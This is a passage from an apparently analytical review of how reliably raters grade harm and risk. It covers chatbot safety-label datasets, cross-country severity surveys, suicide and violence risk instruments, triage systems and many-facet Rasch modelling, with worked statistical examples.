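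Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, collected labels for 1,275 chatbot requests, chosen because automated classifiers were unsure about them. Raters could label a request "completely safe," "uncertain safe," "uncertain harmful" or "completely harmful," so the scale measured how sure they were rather than how severe the harm would be. On the 225 requests that more than one person labeled, most disagreements were between neighboring grades. With the four grades reduced to safe or harmful, kappa was 0.55. If the two labels were equally common, this would mean that two raters disagreed on a little over a fifth of the requests.

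Van Doren and Ford had 17 trained annotators grade 2,904 chatbot replies on a five-point harm scale. Each grade had a short description, from no negative impact to severe and potentially irreversible harm, and a typical reply received about 16 ratings. Their alpha of about 0.80 is the highest in this group of studies, but they calculated it on pooled replies from four very different models, which raises alpha.

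| Study | Raters | Cases | Scale | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wulczyn and colleagues | Crowd workers, at least 10 per comment | 115,737 Wikipedia comments | Attack or not | Alpha 0.45 |
| Kumar and colleagues | 17,280 crowd workers, 5 per comment | 107,620 social media comments | Five grades of toxicity | All five raters matched on 15% |
| *BeaverTails* | Crowd workers, 3.34 per pair on average | 99,734 question-and-answer pairs | Safe or unsafe | 82% raw agreement |
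| Ji and colleagues | 28 full-time annotators and their supervisors | 265,000 question-and-answer pairs | Safe or unsafe, plus three severity levels | 84–88% raw agreement, not separated by label |
| Van Doren and Ford | 17 trained annotators | 2,904 chatbot replies | Five grades of harm | Alpha about 0.80 |
| Ferrao and colleagues | More than one annotator per request | 225 difficult requests | Four grades, reduced to safe or harmful | Kappa 0.55 |

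We can't rank these datasets by their agreement figures, because the measures and the difficulty of the cases differ too much. It is also hard to say how much reliability a team gains by asking for a yes or no instead of a grade. Merging grades never lowers raw agreement, because raters who matched on the full scale still match afterwards, but it can lower chance-corrected agreement. In the earlier example of 100 conversations, kappa was 0.86 for the whole ladder but 0.23 for the decision whether to bring in a human.

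Merging grades also doesn't settle the hardest cases. "Uncertain safe" and "uncertain harmful" are adjacent on Ferrao and colleagues' scale, but they become opposite labels when the scale is reduced to two grades.

### Severity in eight countries

A rater using a five-point scale can't say that one harm is a hundred times worse than another. Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, therefore asked people to express severity as sums of money. They surveyed 1,696 Facebook users, about 200 each in Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, the Philippines, Turkey, the United States and Vietnam.

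The survey covered 66 kinds of harmful content, and each participant saw a random 33 of them. Participants imagined coming across an example on Facebook, such as a post that calls people from a certain country insects. They said how much they would fine the person who posted it, and how much Facebook should spend to remove it immediately, ahead of other content. They could enter any number from zero up. They also rated, on a five-point scale, how upsetting the content was.

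Some people proposed absurd sums, including a fine of 10^17 dollars, so the researchers capped the highest 5% of answers. They then rescaled each person's answers to run from 0 to 550,000, to make them comparable across currencies and ideas about money. For each country, they measured the severity of a kind of content as the average of its mean fine and its mean removal spending.

The researchers sorted the 66 kinds of content from least to most severe in each country and fitted an exponential curve to the scores:

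severity = A × e^(k × position)

Position runs from 1 for the least severe kind of content to 66 for the most severe. A is the starting level and k is the rate at which severity grows with position. This pattern fitted all eight countries, with k ranging from 0.015 in India to 0.031 in Vietnam. Severity doubled about every 46 positions in India and about every 24 in the United States, where k was 0.029.

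The harms differed far more in severity when rated in money than when rated by upset. In the United States, child exploitation imagery scored almost 15 times as high as engagement abuse (mostly clickbait) in the money ratings, but only 1.9 times as high on the five-point upset scale. Jiang and colleagues conclude that ordinary rating scales understate the worst harms.

The conclusion is plausible, but the two ratios are hard to compare. The scale measured upset rather than punishment or urgency, and its ratio depends on where the numbering starts. If the grades ran from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, the ratio would be 2.5. The ratio from the money answers depends on the rescaling, which set each person's lowest answer to zero.

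The exponential curve also warrants some caution, because sorting the scores guarantees that they rise, and the shape of the rise depends on which 66 kinds of content the researchers included. A list with more kinds of spam would have a longer flat stretch at the bottom. The curve also fits the extremes poorly. For the United States, it predicts that the worst kind of content is about 6.6 times as severe as the mildest, less than half the ratio in the data.

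If severity does climb this steeply near the top, treating grades as evenly spaced, as quadratically weighted kappa does, is a mistake.

Countries agreed less about the order of the harms. The correlation between two countries' rankings was lowest for Egypt and Vietnam (0.63) and highest for India and the Philippines (0.89). Clickbait came last or second to last in every country, but the position of marijuana sales varied widely. For sexualization of minors and for depictions of self-injury, the highest and lowest rankings were 45 places apart. For 18 of the 66 kinds of content, the gap was at least half the length of the list.

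Countries agreed most about the harms at the top and bottom of the overall ranking. Some of this agreement was inevitable, because a harm near the top overall can't be near the bottom in many countries. Each country's score for each kind of content also came from only about 100 people, so chance could easily reorder harms with similar scores.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that platforms could set moderation rules for groups of similar countries. They found five groups: Brazil and the United States, India and the Philippines, Vietnam and Indonesia, Egypt alone, and Turkey alone. But the groups were only weakly separated, so there is little support for giving each its own rules. Their average silhouette score, which measures how distinct groups are and has a maximum of 1, was 0.13.

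These correlations are between national averages, so we can't compare them with the alphas and kappas for individual raters. Averaging removes most personal differences, so two countries could have identical rankings even if people within each country disagreed strongly.

Fines are also a problematic measure of severity, because they depend on how much punishment someone deserves as well as on how bad the harm is. Someone might think that photos of self-injury are very harmful and still not want to fine the distressed person who posted them, whereas a fine is an obvious response to fraud. This may partly explain why financial harms ranked well above self-harm and violence in the combined sample, with a median position of 15.5 from the top, against 28.5 and 31. The question about removal spending has a similar problem, since it measures how urgently people want a platform to act.

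The researchers chose these questions on the principle that worse harms deserve heavier punishment and faster action. That is a reasonable starting point, but they assumed the link between severity and response instead of testing it.

### How people weigh different aspects of harm

Scheuerman and colleagues, whose team overlapped with Jiang's, studied the reasoning behind such rankings. They interviewed 52 people, who each sorted 20 kinds of content by severity and explained their choices. Thirty-five worked in content moderation or platform policy, five had other relevant expertise, such as in law or mental health, and 12 were ordinary social media users. The researchers did not calculate an agreement coefficient, because they wanted to know what made one harm worse than another.

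The harm that content causes can be grouped into four types. Physical harm covers injury and death. Emotional harm ranges from annoyance to trauma. Relational harm is damage to reputation or relationships, and financial harm is the loss of money or property, including online accounts. One act can cause several types at once. For example, publishing someone's intimate photos without consent can distress them, damage their reputation and make them lose their job.

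Eight dimensions made a harm seem more or less severe:

| Dimension | What people considered |
|---|---|
| Perspective | Whether they were thinking of the person who caused the harm, the viewer or the target |
| Intent | Whether the harm seemed deliberate |
| Agency | Whether the person harmed had a choice |
| Experience | Their own history with that kind of harm |
| Scale | How many people it affected, or how many attackers there were |
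| Urgency | How quickly someone needed to act |
| Vulnerability | Whether the target was easy to harm, as children and animals are |
| Sphere | Whether it happened in public or in private |

The researchers also discuss a ninth, the medium. Twenty-seven people considered images and video worse than text.

For most dimensions, people agreed on what made harm worse. They thought it was more severe if it affected more people or if the target was a child, and nearly everyone ranked direct harm to children as the most severe kind of content. They disagreed about whether harm was worse in public or in private. One person thought private sexual blackmail was especially dangerous because victims don't know whom to turn to, while another stressed that public harassment drives people out of online spaces.

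People can also agree on every dimension of severity and still grade content differently, because they weight the dimensions differently. Suppose two raters both give a private blackmail message 1 out of 10 for scale and 9 for how little choice the target had, and both give a false rumor about an election 9 and 3. If the first rater gives scale 70% of the weight, the blackmail gets 3.4 overall and the rumor gets 7.2. If the second gives it 30%, the blackmail gets 6.6 and the rumor gets 4.8. The first rater therefore considers the rumor worse, and the second considers the blackmail worse.

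In the interviews, some people were lenient about parents who post photos of their naked children, because the parents mean no harm. Others rated the same photos as more severe because a stranger might misuse them. A former deputy sheriff ranked pornography as the worst kind of content because she associated it with violence. No one else ranked it as highly severe.

In the running example, the important dimensions are agency and vulnerability. Some people interviewed by Scheuerman and colleagues considered content that encourages self-harm less severe than other physical harms, because the viewer still decides whether to act on it. A rater who reasons this way might judge a risky answer about medicine to be fairly mild, while one who thinks the user is too distressed to choose freely would judge it to be severe.

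Ordinary users ranked the promotion of self-injury and eating disorders as less severe, on average, than the industry experts did. The researchers suggest that the experts may have seen more of its effects through their work. The comparison included only 12 ordinary users and no statistical test, so it is weak evidence of a general gap. But if the gap is real, a chatbot company that replaced its specialist raters with members of the public would get lower severity grades for self-harm, even if its written standard stayed the same.

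## Agreement on risk levels in clinical practice

Clinicians who grade risk have professional training, and their grades can affect what happens to a patient the same day. They tend to agree about patients at the top and bottom of a scale but much less about those in between, where many of the hard treatment decisions are.

### Suicide risk

A clinician assessing suicide risk normally interviews the patient and reads the records. Some clinicians then grade the risk from experience alone, while others use an instrument such as the Columbia scale. Torino, Delvecchio and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing structured versus unstructured suicide risk assessment across health professionals*, describe the scale's screening version as six questions whose answers lead to a grade of low, moderate or high.

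*Beyond the Flag* sets out the usual clinical response to each of its four risk levels. If someone mentions suicide without any sign of personal risk, making resources available is enough. Passive ideation calls for talking with the person, making a safety plan and scheduling a follow-up appointment. Once someone is considering a method or has access to one, a clinician should evaluate them promptly, discuss putting the means out of reach and consider more intensive care. An attempt, or an immediate plan to make one, is an emergency. The user in the running example is near the line between the second and third levels, where the response changes from a scheduled appointment to a prompt evaluation.

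Kolochowski, Kreckeler and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability of Suicide Risk Estimates*, tested how well people agree without an instrument. They gave 256 psychotherapists and psychology students 24 vignettes (short case descriptions) of patients at low, moderate, severe or extreme risk. Chance-corrected agreement (AC1) was 0.44 among the psychotherapists and 0.35 among the students. If the raters used the four grades about equally often, two psychotherapists chose the same grade for about 58% of the vignettes and two students for about 51%.

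Two weeks later, the participants graded the same vignettes again. The psychotherapists' agreement with their own earlier grades was 0.59 and the students' was 0.47. On the same assumption, this means they repeated their grades for about 69% and 60% of the vignettes. A typical psychotherapist therefore changed the grade for almost a third of them. Two psychotherapists disagreed with each other only somewhat more often, so much of their disagreement may come from each person's inconsistency rather than lasting differences of opinion. According to Torino and colleagues, only 56% of the participants completed the second round, and they may have been more careful than the rest.

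Agreement was highest for the vignettes at low and extreme risk. Part of this pattern would appear even if all the patients were equally hard to judge, because the scale has no grades beyond its two ends. Suppose raters perceive the right level 70% of the time, one level too high 15% of the time and one level too low 15% of the time. For a patient in the middle of the scale, two raters will match 53.5% of the time (0.70² + 0.15² + 0.15²). For a patient at the bottom, a rater who errs downward still has to choose the lowest grade, so raters are right 85% of the time and two of them match 74.5% of the time (0.85² + 0.15²).

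Torino and colleagues have designed a randomized experiment to test whether the Columbia scale helps people agree on risk levels, with participants ranging from psychiatrists to members of the public. They expect agreement to be lowest for moderate risk in every group. Comparing ratings made with and without the scale will need care, because participants without it will rate risk from 1 to 9, and the researchers will then sort those ratings into three grades. Ratings of 3 and 4 will fall into different grades even though they are nearly the same. The researchers plan to check whether other cut-offs change the result.

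Agreement was much higher in *Beyond the Flag*. Three psychiatrists independently graded 20 posts from a Reddit forum about suicide, using the same written definitions. Quadratically weighted kappa was 0.94 to 0.96, and each pair of psychiatrists disagreed on two or three posts, never by more than one level.

The weights explain only part of the gap between these figures and those of Kolochowski and colleagues. If the 20 posts had the same mix of grades as the full dataset, AC1 would be about 0.80 to 0.87, still nearly twice the psychotherapists' 0.44. The written definitions probably helped the psychiatrists agree, since they refer to things found in a post, such as a goodbye or a method. All three psychiatrists also worked in the same hospital department.

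The mix of posts also favored agreement. The researchers had deliberately looked for posts at the ends of the scale, and about two-thirds of the dataset is at the lowest or highest level. Only a tenth is at the passive ideation level, so a random 20 posts would include about two, far too few to test agreement on the line between passive ideation and thinking about a method. With a sample this small, a pair who agreed on 18 of the 20 posts might agree on anywhere from 68% to 99% of posts in the long run. The researchers conclude only that psychiatrists other than the author can understand the definitions. A single psychiatrist graded the other 496 posts.

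*Detecting suicidality among adolescent outpatients* compares treating clinicians' judgments of real patients with those of trained raters who used a structured assessment. The clinicians and raters put 70% of 218 adolescents with mood disorders in the same class (no suicidality, suicidal thoughts or suicidal acts), but weighted kappa was only 0.335. Most of the matches were adolescents both groups classed as not suicidal. Of the 30 adolescents the raters put in the most serious class, the clinicians put 3 in that class and classed 15 as not suicidal. Some of this disagreement probably arose because the clinicians and raters had asked different questions, which can't happen when everyone reads the same vignette.

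### Violence risk

Staff at psychiatric units and child protection institutions often have to judge whether a young person might become violent within hours of that person's arrival. V-RISK-Y is a checklist for making this judgment about people aged 12 to 18. The rater marks each of 12 items, such as past violence, substance use and lack of empathy, as "no," "maybe/moderate," "yes" or "don't know." The rater then grades the overall risk as low, moderate or high, using the answers as a guide rather than adding them up. Psychologists call this method structured professional judgment. A high grade can lead to a fuller assessment or immediate measures to prevent violence.

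Laake, Roaldset and colleagues (2024), in *Interrater reliability of the violence risk assessment checklist for youth*, had 163 staff in Norway and Sweden fill in the checklist for three one-page vignettes. The ICC for the overall grade was 0.97, which is excellent on Koo and Li's scale. The published counts show less agreement than that figure suggests. Leaving out missing grades, they are:

| Vignette | Low | Moderate | High | Chance that two raters match |
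|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farhad | 1 | 31 | 115 | 65% |
| Peter | 1 | 16 | 126 | 79% |
| Jeanette | 124 | 12 | 0 | 84% |

The ICC is high mainly because almost everyone graded Jeanette lower than the other two. Two members of staff would give Farhad different grades about a third of the time. Most raters considered Jeanette low risk and the other two high risk, so the study has no case that is typically rated moderate.

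The ICCs for single items ranged from 0.94 for past violence to 0.01 for severe symptoms of mental disorder. On the symptoms item, 10 people answered "no" for Farhad, 19 "don't know," 62 "maybe" and 68 "yes," and answers for the other two vignettes were similarly divided. The ICC is close to zero partly because people disagreed about each vignette and partly because the answers differed so little between vignettes. Laake and colleagues note that the vignettes described few typical symptoms and no diagnoses. In an earlier pilot, the same item had an ICC of 0.66. As with toxic comments, people can agree on an overall grade without agreeing on the reasons for it.

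START:AV, another instrument for adolescents, covers eight outcomes, including violence to others, suicide and running away. The clinician rates about two dozen aspects of the young person's life, each as both a strength and a vulnerability, and then grades the risk of each outcome as low, moderate or high. The instructions allow the grade to reflect how likely the outcome is, how severe it would be, or both. Two clinicians may therefore give the same grade for different reasons, or give different grades even though they agree on the facts.

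*Prospective Field Validation of the START:AV in a Dutch Secure Youth Care Sample* (De Beuf, de Vogel and colleagues, 2021) examines the instrument in daily use. The clinicians who filled it in were responsible for the adolescents' treatment and knew them personally. Research assistants graded 30 of the same cases from files alone. *Taking "the boss" into the real world* (De Beuf, de Ruiter and colleagues, 2021) describes two earlier studies in which trained researchers did all the grading, one of young offenders on probation and one of a similar group in Lithuania. The table compares the ICCs.

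| Judgment | Probation study, 12 cases | Lithuanian study, 30 cases | Dutch daily practice, 30 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total for vulnerabilities | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| Total for strengths | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Violence to others | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Substance abuse | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Victimization | 0.86 | Not given | 0.62 |
| Suicide | 0.52 | Not given | 0.86 |

Agreement on the totals was far lower in daily practice than in the earlier studies. The real gap is probably wider, because the Dutch figures for the totals are consistency ICCs, which ignore whether one rater grades more harshly than another, while the earlier figures measure absolute agreement. But clinicians and research assistants agreed about violence at least as well as the researchers in the earlier studies had, possibly because the violence grade closely followed whether the adolescent had ever been violent,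 which both groups could find in the file. The ICC for suicide is less impressive than it looks, because clinicians graded 85% of the adolescents in the full sample as low risk, so the figure depends on a few cases.

De Beuf and colleagues give several reasons why clinicians agree less at work than in research. At work, clinicians gather their own information instead of all receiving the same packet, and nobody checks their grades as closely. They may also like or dislike a patient, or be under pressure to give a grade that allows a transfer.

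### Emergency triage

Triage nurses choose a level before the patient has a diagnosis. Nurses who use the Manchester Triage System, an alternative to the Emergency Severity Index described earlier, pick one of 52 flowcharts to match the patient's complaint, then look for the sign or symptom that decides the level. *Pediatric emergency triage systems* gives the maximum wait for each level: none for red, 10 minutes for orange, an hour for yellow, two hours for green and four hours for blue. The level therefore determines the response by rule, whereas a suicide risk grade usually doesn't.

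In *Nurses' accuracy and self-perceived ability using the Emergency Severity Index triage tool*, 69 nurses at four Swiss hospitals graded 30 written scenarios with an alpha of 0.78. Within single hospitals, alpha ranged from 0.78 to 0.84, so local habits made little difference in most of them. Studies of the same index with real patients produced somewhat lower coefficients. Two nurses who graded 20 patients for *The Diagnostic Evaluation of the SINEH Cardiopulmonary Triage Scale* agreed with a kappa of 0.605. In *Accuracy of the Emergency Department Triage System using the Emergency Severity Index*, weighted kappa between nurses and a physician was 0.701. Because kappa, weighted kappa and alpha are different coefficients, these results are only weak evidence that nurses agree less about real patients.

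The Manchester system has similar results. In *Reliability analysis of the Manchester Triage System*, 361 nurses graded written cases. Kappa ranged from 0.55 to 0.78, both for agreement with a reference standard and for each nurse's agreement with their own answers at another time. Both kinds of agreement differed between more and less experienced nurses. Whether a nurse picked the right deciding sign explained 77% of the variation in correct levels, while picking the right flowchart explained 16%. Nurses who choose different flowcharts can therefore still reach the same level if they notice the same sign.

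Nurses seem to agree on urgency more than psychotherapists agree on suicide risk. *Accuracy of the Emergency Department Triage System* cites a study at a Boston hospital in which a researcher and the triage nurses chose the same one of five levels for 77% of patients and were one level apart for another 22%. The psychotherapists matched on about 58% of vignettes, even though they had only four grades to choose from. This may be partly because nurses can observe or measure many of the signs they use, such as breathing or temperature, while a suicide risk grade depends heavily on what the patient says.

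### Clear cases and shared information

Researchers usually want their test cases to cover the whole scale, which raises reliability. *Testing the psychometric properties of the risk-rescue rating scale* (Stangeland, Hanssen-Bauer and Siqveland, 2025) gives enough detail to estimate the size of this effect. The scale scores how dangerous a past suicide attempt was, from 16 to 83 points, using observable criteria such as the medical treatment needed. After half an hour of instruction, 28 clinicians watched five role-played interviews and rated each attempt. Their ratings had an ICC of 0.93.

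One of the five attempts averaged 17 points, at the bottom of the scale, and another averaged 80, near the top. The researchers had intended the other three to be moderate, and these averaged 39, 40 and 57. Applying the ICC formula to the published averages and standard deviations gives 0.93 for all five cases, but only about 0.59 for the three moderate ones. Three cases are too few for a precise estimate, but the same clinicians would have looked far less reliable without the two extreme cases.

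Vignettes and recordings also give every rater the same information. In a clinic, one clinician may ask about a plan and another may not, or the patient may tell them different things. Tests that use vignettes or recordings measure only how differently people interpret the same information. They are therefore a poor guide to agreement in clinics but a fairly good guide to agreement among people who label chatbot conversations, because those people all read the same text. Even when the labelers agree, the text may be missing something that a clinician would have asked about.

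### Agreement and accuracy

Kolochowski and colleagues warn that suicide risk grades might fail to predict suicidal behavior even when clinicians agree on them. Torino and colleagues report that, in previous research, even trained clinicians predicted suicide only slightly better than chance. They also cite studies in which Columbia scale ratings predicted later suicidal behavior well, but they stress that the scale is meant to spot warning signs and connect people to help.

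Suicide is hard to predict partly because it is rare. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 people whom clinicians assess will die by suicide within a year, and the clinicians all agree on whom to grade as high risk. If they give that grade to 60 of the 100 and to 10% of everyone else, they will grade 10,050 people as high risk. Of these, 60 people, or 0.6%, will die by suicide that year. The other 40 deaths will be among people with lower grades.

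This is the main argument against using the grades to decide who gets care. A service that helped only the high-risk group would offer nothing to 40 of the people who died, and if it admitted everyone in that group to a hospital, it would admit 9,990 people who would have survived the year anyway. Admission may also harm patients. *An Experimental Investigation of Factors that Influence Clinicians' Decisions to Hospitalize Suicidal Patients* (Coyle, 2020) reviews studies in which people with more past psychiatric admissions were at greater risk of later suicidal behavior, even after the researchers allowed for earlier attempts and suicidal thoughts. But hospitals may have admitted these people more often because their risk was already higher in ways nobody had measured.

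The argument is weaker against using a grade to choose what help to offer first. Someone with a method at hand needs help putting it out of reach today, whether or not anyone can predict what they will do this year. But the argument applies to a chatbot that offers support only above a certain risk level. Even if its classifier matched clinicians' grades perfectly, many of the people who later came to harm could be below that level.

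Violence in institutions is much more common than suicide, and the grades predict it better. In De Beuf and colleagues' study, 74% of the adolescents were physically aggressive in the four months after their assessment. The violence grade had an AUC of 0.71, which is the chance that a randomly chosen adolescent who became aggressive had a higher grade than one who did not, counting ties as half. Guessing would score 0.5. *Predictive accuracy of the Violence Risk Assessment Checklist for Youth* reports a similar AUC of 0.76 from the pilot of V-RISK-Y. However, START:AV grades for running away did no better than chance. For the three outcomes where De Beuf and colleagues could make the comparison (substance use, self-injury and victimization), the clinicians' grades did not significantly improve on knowing whether the outcome had happened before.

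Low agreement limits accuracy, because when two raters give different grades, at least one must be wrong about the risk. Across eight START:AV outcomes, the grades with higher agreement tended to predict better (a correlation of 0.67), although eight outcomes are too few to rule out chance. Laake and colleagues cite a study of psychiatric inpatients in which predictions of violence were more accurate when the raters agreed. But they note that some items on the adult version of their checklist predicted violence well despite poor agreement. Dropping every item on which raters disagree could therefore make an instrument less accurate.

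Accuracy can be low in triage too. In *Manchester triage system in paediatric emergency care*, Van Veen, Steyerberg and colleagues (2008) had nurses at two Dutch hospitals grade over 16,000 children with a computerized version of the system, which worked out the urgency level from the signs the nurses selected. *Pediatric emergency triage systems* reports that in a major validation of a computerized version, the level matched a reference scale for only 34% of patients, was too urgent for 54%, and was not urgent enough for 12%. Two nurses who selected the same signs would have agreed on the level even when it was wrong. Most errors were over-response, which makes other patients wait longer but is usually less dangerous than under-response.

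### From a risk level to a decision

In *Effect of Patient and Therapist Factors on Suicide Risk Assessment*, Berman, Stark and colleagues (2015) asked 333 clinicians to read two vignettes and rate both the likelihood of suicide and the need for hospitalization. Some clinicians who rated a patient as high risk would not have sought admission, while others who rated the patient as low risk would have. Clinicians perceived a higher risk when the patient had access to excess medication.

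Coyle thought those vignettes were unrealistic because they left out much of what clinicians normally ask about, such as whether the patient has a plan and intends to act on it. Coyle wrote four new vignettes that included this information. After reading each one, 155 clinicians rated the likelihood of suicide in the next 24 hours from 0 to 100, chose one of five risk grades from minimal to extreme, and said whether they would recommend admission.

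Clinicians recommended admission 51% of the time, with a range of 42% to 56% across the four patients. At those rates, two clinicians picked at random would agree about admission roughly 51% of the time, hardly more often than if they had tossed coins. Coyle deliberately wrote borderline cases, in which either decision would be reasonable. Such cases reduce agreement, whereas clear ones inflate it, so this result doesn't mean that clinicians usually agree so little.

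The correlation between the risk grade and the decision to recommend admission was 0.50. Clinicians who saw more risk were more likely to recommend admission, but the grade left much of the decision unexplained. Coyle notes that American guidelines describe the aims of hospitalization but give no explicit criteria for when to use it. Without such criteria, each clinician has to decide how much risk justifies admission.

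Agreement also depended on the format of the question. Differences between clinicians accounted for 63% of the variation in the 0-to-100 ratings, 33% in admission decisions and 14% in the five grades. One clinician might rate a patient at 30 and another might rate the same patient at 70, although both called the risk "moderate." The average rating was 50, which would be extremely high as a percentage chance of dying within a day, so many clinicians probably used the numbers as a loose measure of concern. A developer who collected only these ratings would learn more about how clinicians use the scale than about the patients.

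Coyle also varied whether each patient had a diagnosis of borderline personality disorder or a history of psychiatric admissions, and neither made a significant difference to the decisions. Clinicians who had a medical degree or who thought well of hospitalization were significantly more likely to recommend it. Over 40% of the sample mainly practiced dialectical behavior therapy, which tries to avoid hospital stays, so a different group of clinicians might have admitted more of the same patients.

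## Why raters give the same case different grades

Suppose several people grade the running example, the distressed user who asks about a medicine, for severity from 0 to 4. Part of each grade comes from the conversation, which is more worrying than most. Part comes from the rater's harshness, a steady tendency to grade higher or lower than other people. Raters also use the scale differently, and some hardly ever give a 4. Some reactions depend on both the rater and the case. For example, a pharmacist might grade like everyone else except when a conversation mentions a drug. The rest is error, such as overlooking the first message.

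A low agreement coefficient could come from differences in harshness, from error, or from differences in what raters know. A developer can adjust scores arithmetically for a rater's harshness and reduce error by adding raters, but neither step helps if one rater, such as a pharmacist, knows something that the others don't.

### The many-facet Rasch model

In 1960 the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch modelled a person's chance of answering a test question correctly using the person's ability and the question's difficulty. In the late 1980s John Michael Linacre extended the model to work that somebody has to judge, such as essays, by adding the examiner as a third factor. The factors that affect a grade are called facets, and here they are the case, the question and the rater.

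The model compares the probability that a rater gives grade k with the probability of the grade just below it:

log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ + h − δ − τₖ

Theta (θ) is the severity of the case, and h is the harshness of the rater. Delta (δ) is the difficulty of the question, which is high if only very severe cases get high grades on it. Tau (τₖ) is the extra difficulty of reaching grade k from the grade below. All four are in logits, the units of log odds, so raising θ or h by 1 multiplies the odds of the higher grade by about 2.7.

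The usual equation subtracts the rater's term, so a severe examiner gives lower marks. In hate speech ratings, a "severe" rater is therefore one who finds less hate, as *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) explains. The equation above adds the term instead, so harsher raters give higher grades.

Suppose a question has δ = 0 and steps (the values of τ) at −3, −1, 1 and 3. A rater's most likely grade is the number of steps below θ + h. Rater A has a harshness of 0 and rater B a harshness of 2. Rater C is no harsher than A but avoids the ends of the scale, with outer steps at −5 and 5.

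| Severity of the case (θ) | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

On the first four cases, A and B are always one rung apart, like the two raters in the section on coefficients. None of the three raters ranks a milder case above a worse one, although B and C give some neighboring cases the same grade. The standard model can't represent C because it gives every rater the same steps. A version with separate steps for each rater can, but it needs many more ratings from each person.

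The model has no separate error term because it predicts the probability of each grade, not the grade itself. For the middle case, rater A gives a 2 about 56% of the time, rater B gives a 3 about 57% of the time, and they agree 24% of the time. Two raters exactly as harsh as A would still agree only 40% of the time. Researchers account for cases like the pharmacist's by adding an interaction term that changes a rater's harshness for one kind of case.

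The model can estimate only how harsh raters are relative to one another. If we add 1 to every rater's harshness and subtract 1 from every case's severity, all the predictions stay the same. A developer can therefore use the model to rank cases by severity, but not to find out whether the raters as a group are too harsh or how severe a case must be before a chatbot should bring in a human.

### Measuring hate speech

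In *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) applied the model to about 50,000 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit, rated by about 10,000 US crowd workers. The workers answered ten questions about each comment, including whether it was insulting, dehumanized a group or supported violence. The researchers used the answers to place each comment on a single scale from supportive speech to calls for genocide. Question difficulty ranged from −2.62 for negative sentiment to 3.11 for genocide.

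Comparing how harshly people rate requires some overlap in the comments they rate. Each worker rated twenty comments from the main pool, where each comment went to four workers, and six from a reference set that hundreds of workers rated. If a worker rated the reference comments higher than others did, the model adjusted for that in the worker's other ratings.

The comment scores had a reliability of 0.94. The estimates of raters' harshness were equally reliable, which means that raters differed in harshness by much more than the imprecision of the estimates. Yet Sachdeva and colleagues, using the same data, found only low to moderate agreement between raters on the individual questions. Kennedy and colleagues argue that these findings don't conflict, because a harsh rater and a lenient one should give different answers, so what matters is whether each rater is consistent.

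The reported reliability of the comment scores is probably too high. The model counts a worker's ten answers about a comment as separate pieces of evidence, but a worker who misreads the comment may get all ten wrong. The researchers also chose comments from across the whole scale, which raises reliability, and removed increasing shares of low-quality raters over four rounds of analysis. The finding about harshness also has a weakness, because someone who clicks the same answer throughout a session will look consistently harsh or lenient. Fit statistics, which compare a rater's answers with the model's predictions, can identify some of these raters.

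Whether to correct for harshness depends on the raters' job. According to Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)*, the model treats raters as independent experts, not "scoring machines." If a case is a 3 under a written standard and the rater gives it a 4, the developer may prefer to retrain the rater rather than adjust the score.

### Same order, different level

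Raters who differ only in harshness should put cases in the same order. *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) offers some evidence that this happens. Four people with personal experience of disability rated the harmfulness of 175 chatbot prompts about disability on a scale from 1 to 5. Each rater's median grade fell between 2 and 4, and the medians spanned that whole range. But when the researchers ranked twelve categories of harm by each person's ratings, the rankings were almost identical (correlation 0.99).

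The same four people also graded each prompt as mild, moderate or severe on three other scales: how quickly someone should respond, the legal consequences and the harm to the person. Alpha on these scales was only 0.43 to 0.56. These alphas are not directly comparable with the agreement on rankings, because the rankings use averages over at least ten prompts per category, which removes much of the error, while alpha compares grades for single prompts. The rankings also appear to come from a different scale, the 1-to-5 harmfulness scale, where alpha was 0.63. The spread in median grades is better evidence than the low alphas that the raters agreed on order but differed on level, because it comes from the same scale as the rankings.

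The correlation of 0.99 may also be unusually high. All three researchers were among the raters, and their team had developed the categories and written the prompts, so they may have known which harm each prompt was meant to test. Kim and colleagues report that each rater gave the highest grades to categories close to their own experience, but these differences must have been small if the rankings were nearly identical.

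Harshness is a less convincing explanation for disagreement about the chatbots' replies. Two raters labeled each of 525 replies as harmful or safe, and they disagreed on 27%. Average kappa was 0.31. Agreement was highest for physical harm and stereotyping and very low for pity (0.09) and for erasure (0.18), which means ignoring a disability where it matters. The figures for pity and erasure are imprecise because each category had only about 30 replies. Kim and colleagues argue that the guidelines were not to blame, since raters using them agreed about physical harm. But guidelines can be clear about one harm and vague about another, and pity is much harder to define than a physical harm such as telling someone to touch a hot pan.

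### Responsiveness to severity

The Rasch model assumes that all raters share one underlying scale, so if a group ranks harms differently, its ratings fit the model badly. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*. They measure responsiveness, meaning how strongly a person's or group's ratings rise as violations get worse. This requires a yes-or-no reference for whether a case is a violation, which can come from trained raters who follow guidelines or from the rest of the crowd.

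One of their two measures, the monotonic precision area, tests whether each higher grade is a stronger sign of a violation. For every grade, the researchers calculate its precision, the share of cases with that grade that the reference counts as violations. For grade s, they then calculate:

gain(s) = Σ [precision(s) − highest precision among grades 0 to i], for i from 0 to s − 1

They add up the gains and divide by the largest possible total, which is 6 on a five-grade scale. Suppose the precisions for grades 0 to 4 are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. The gains add up to 4.2, so the score is 0.70. If grades 1, 2 and 3 all had a precision of 0.4, the score would be 0.53, because moving between those grades would carry no information.

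The other measure, the weighted recall area, is the chance that a randomly chosen violation gets a higher grade than a randomly chosen harmless case. It resembles the AUC used in violence risk assessment, except that ties count as zero.

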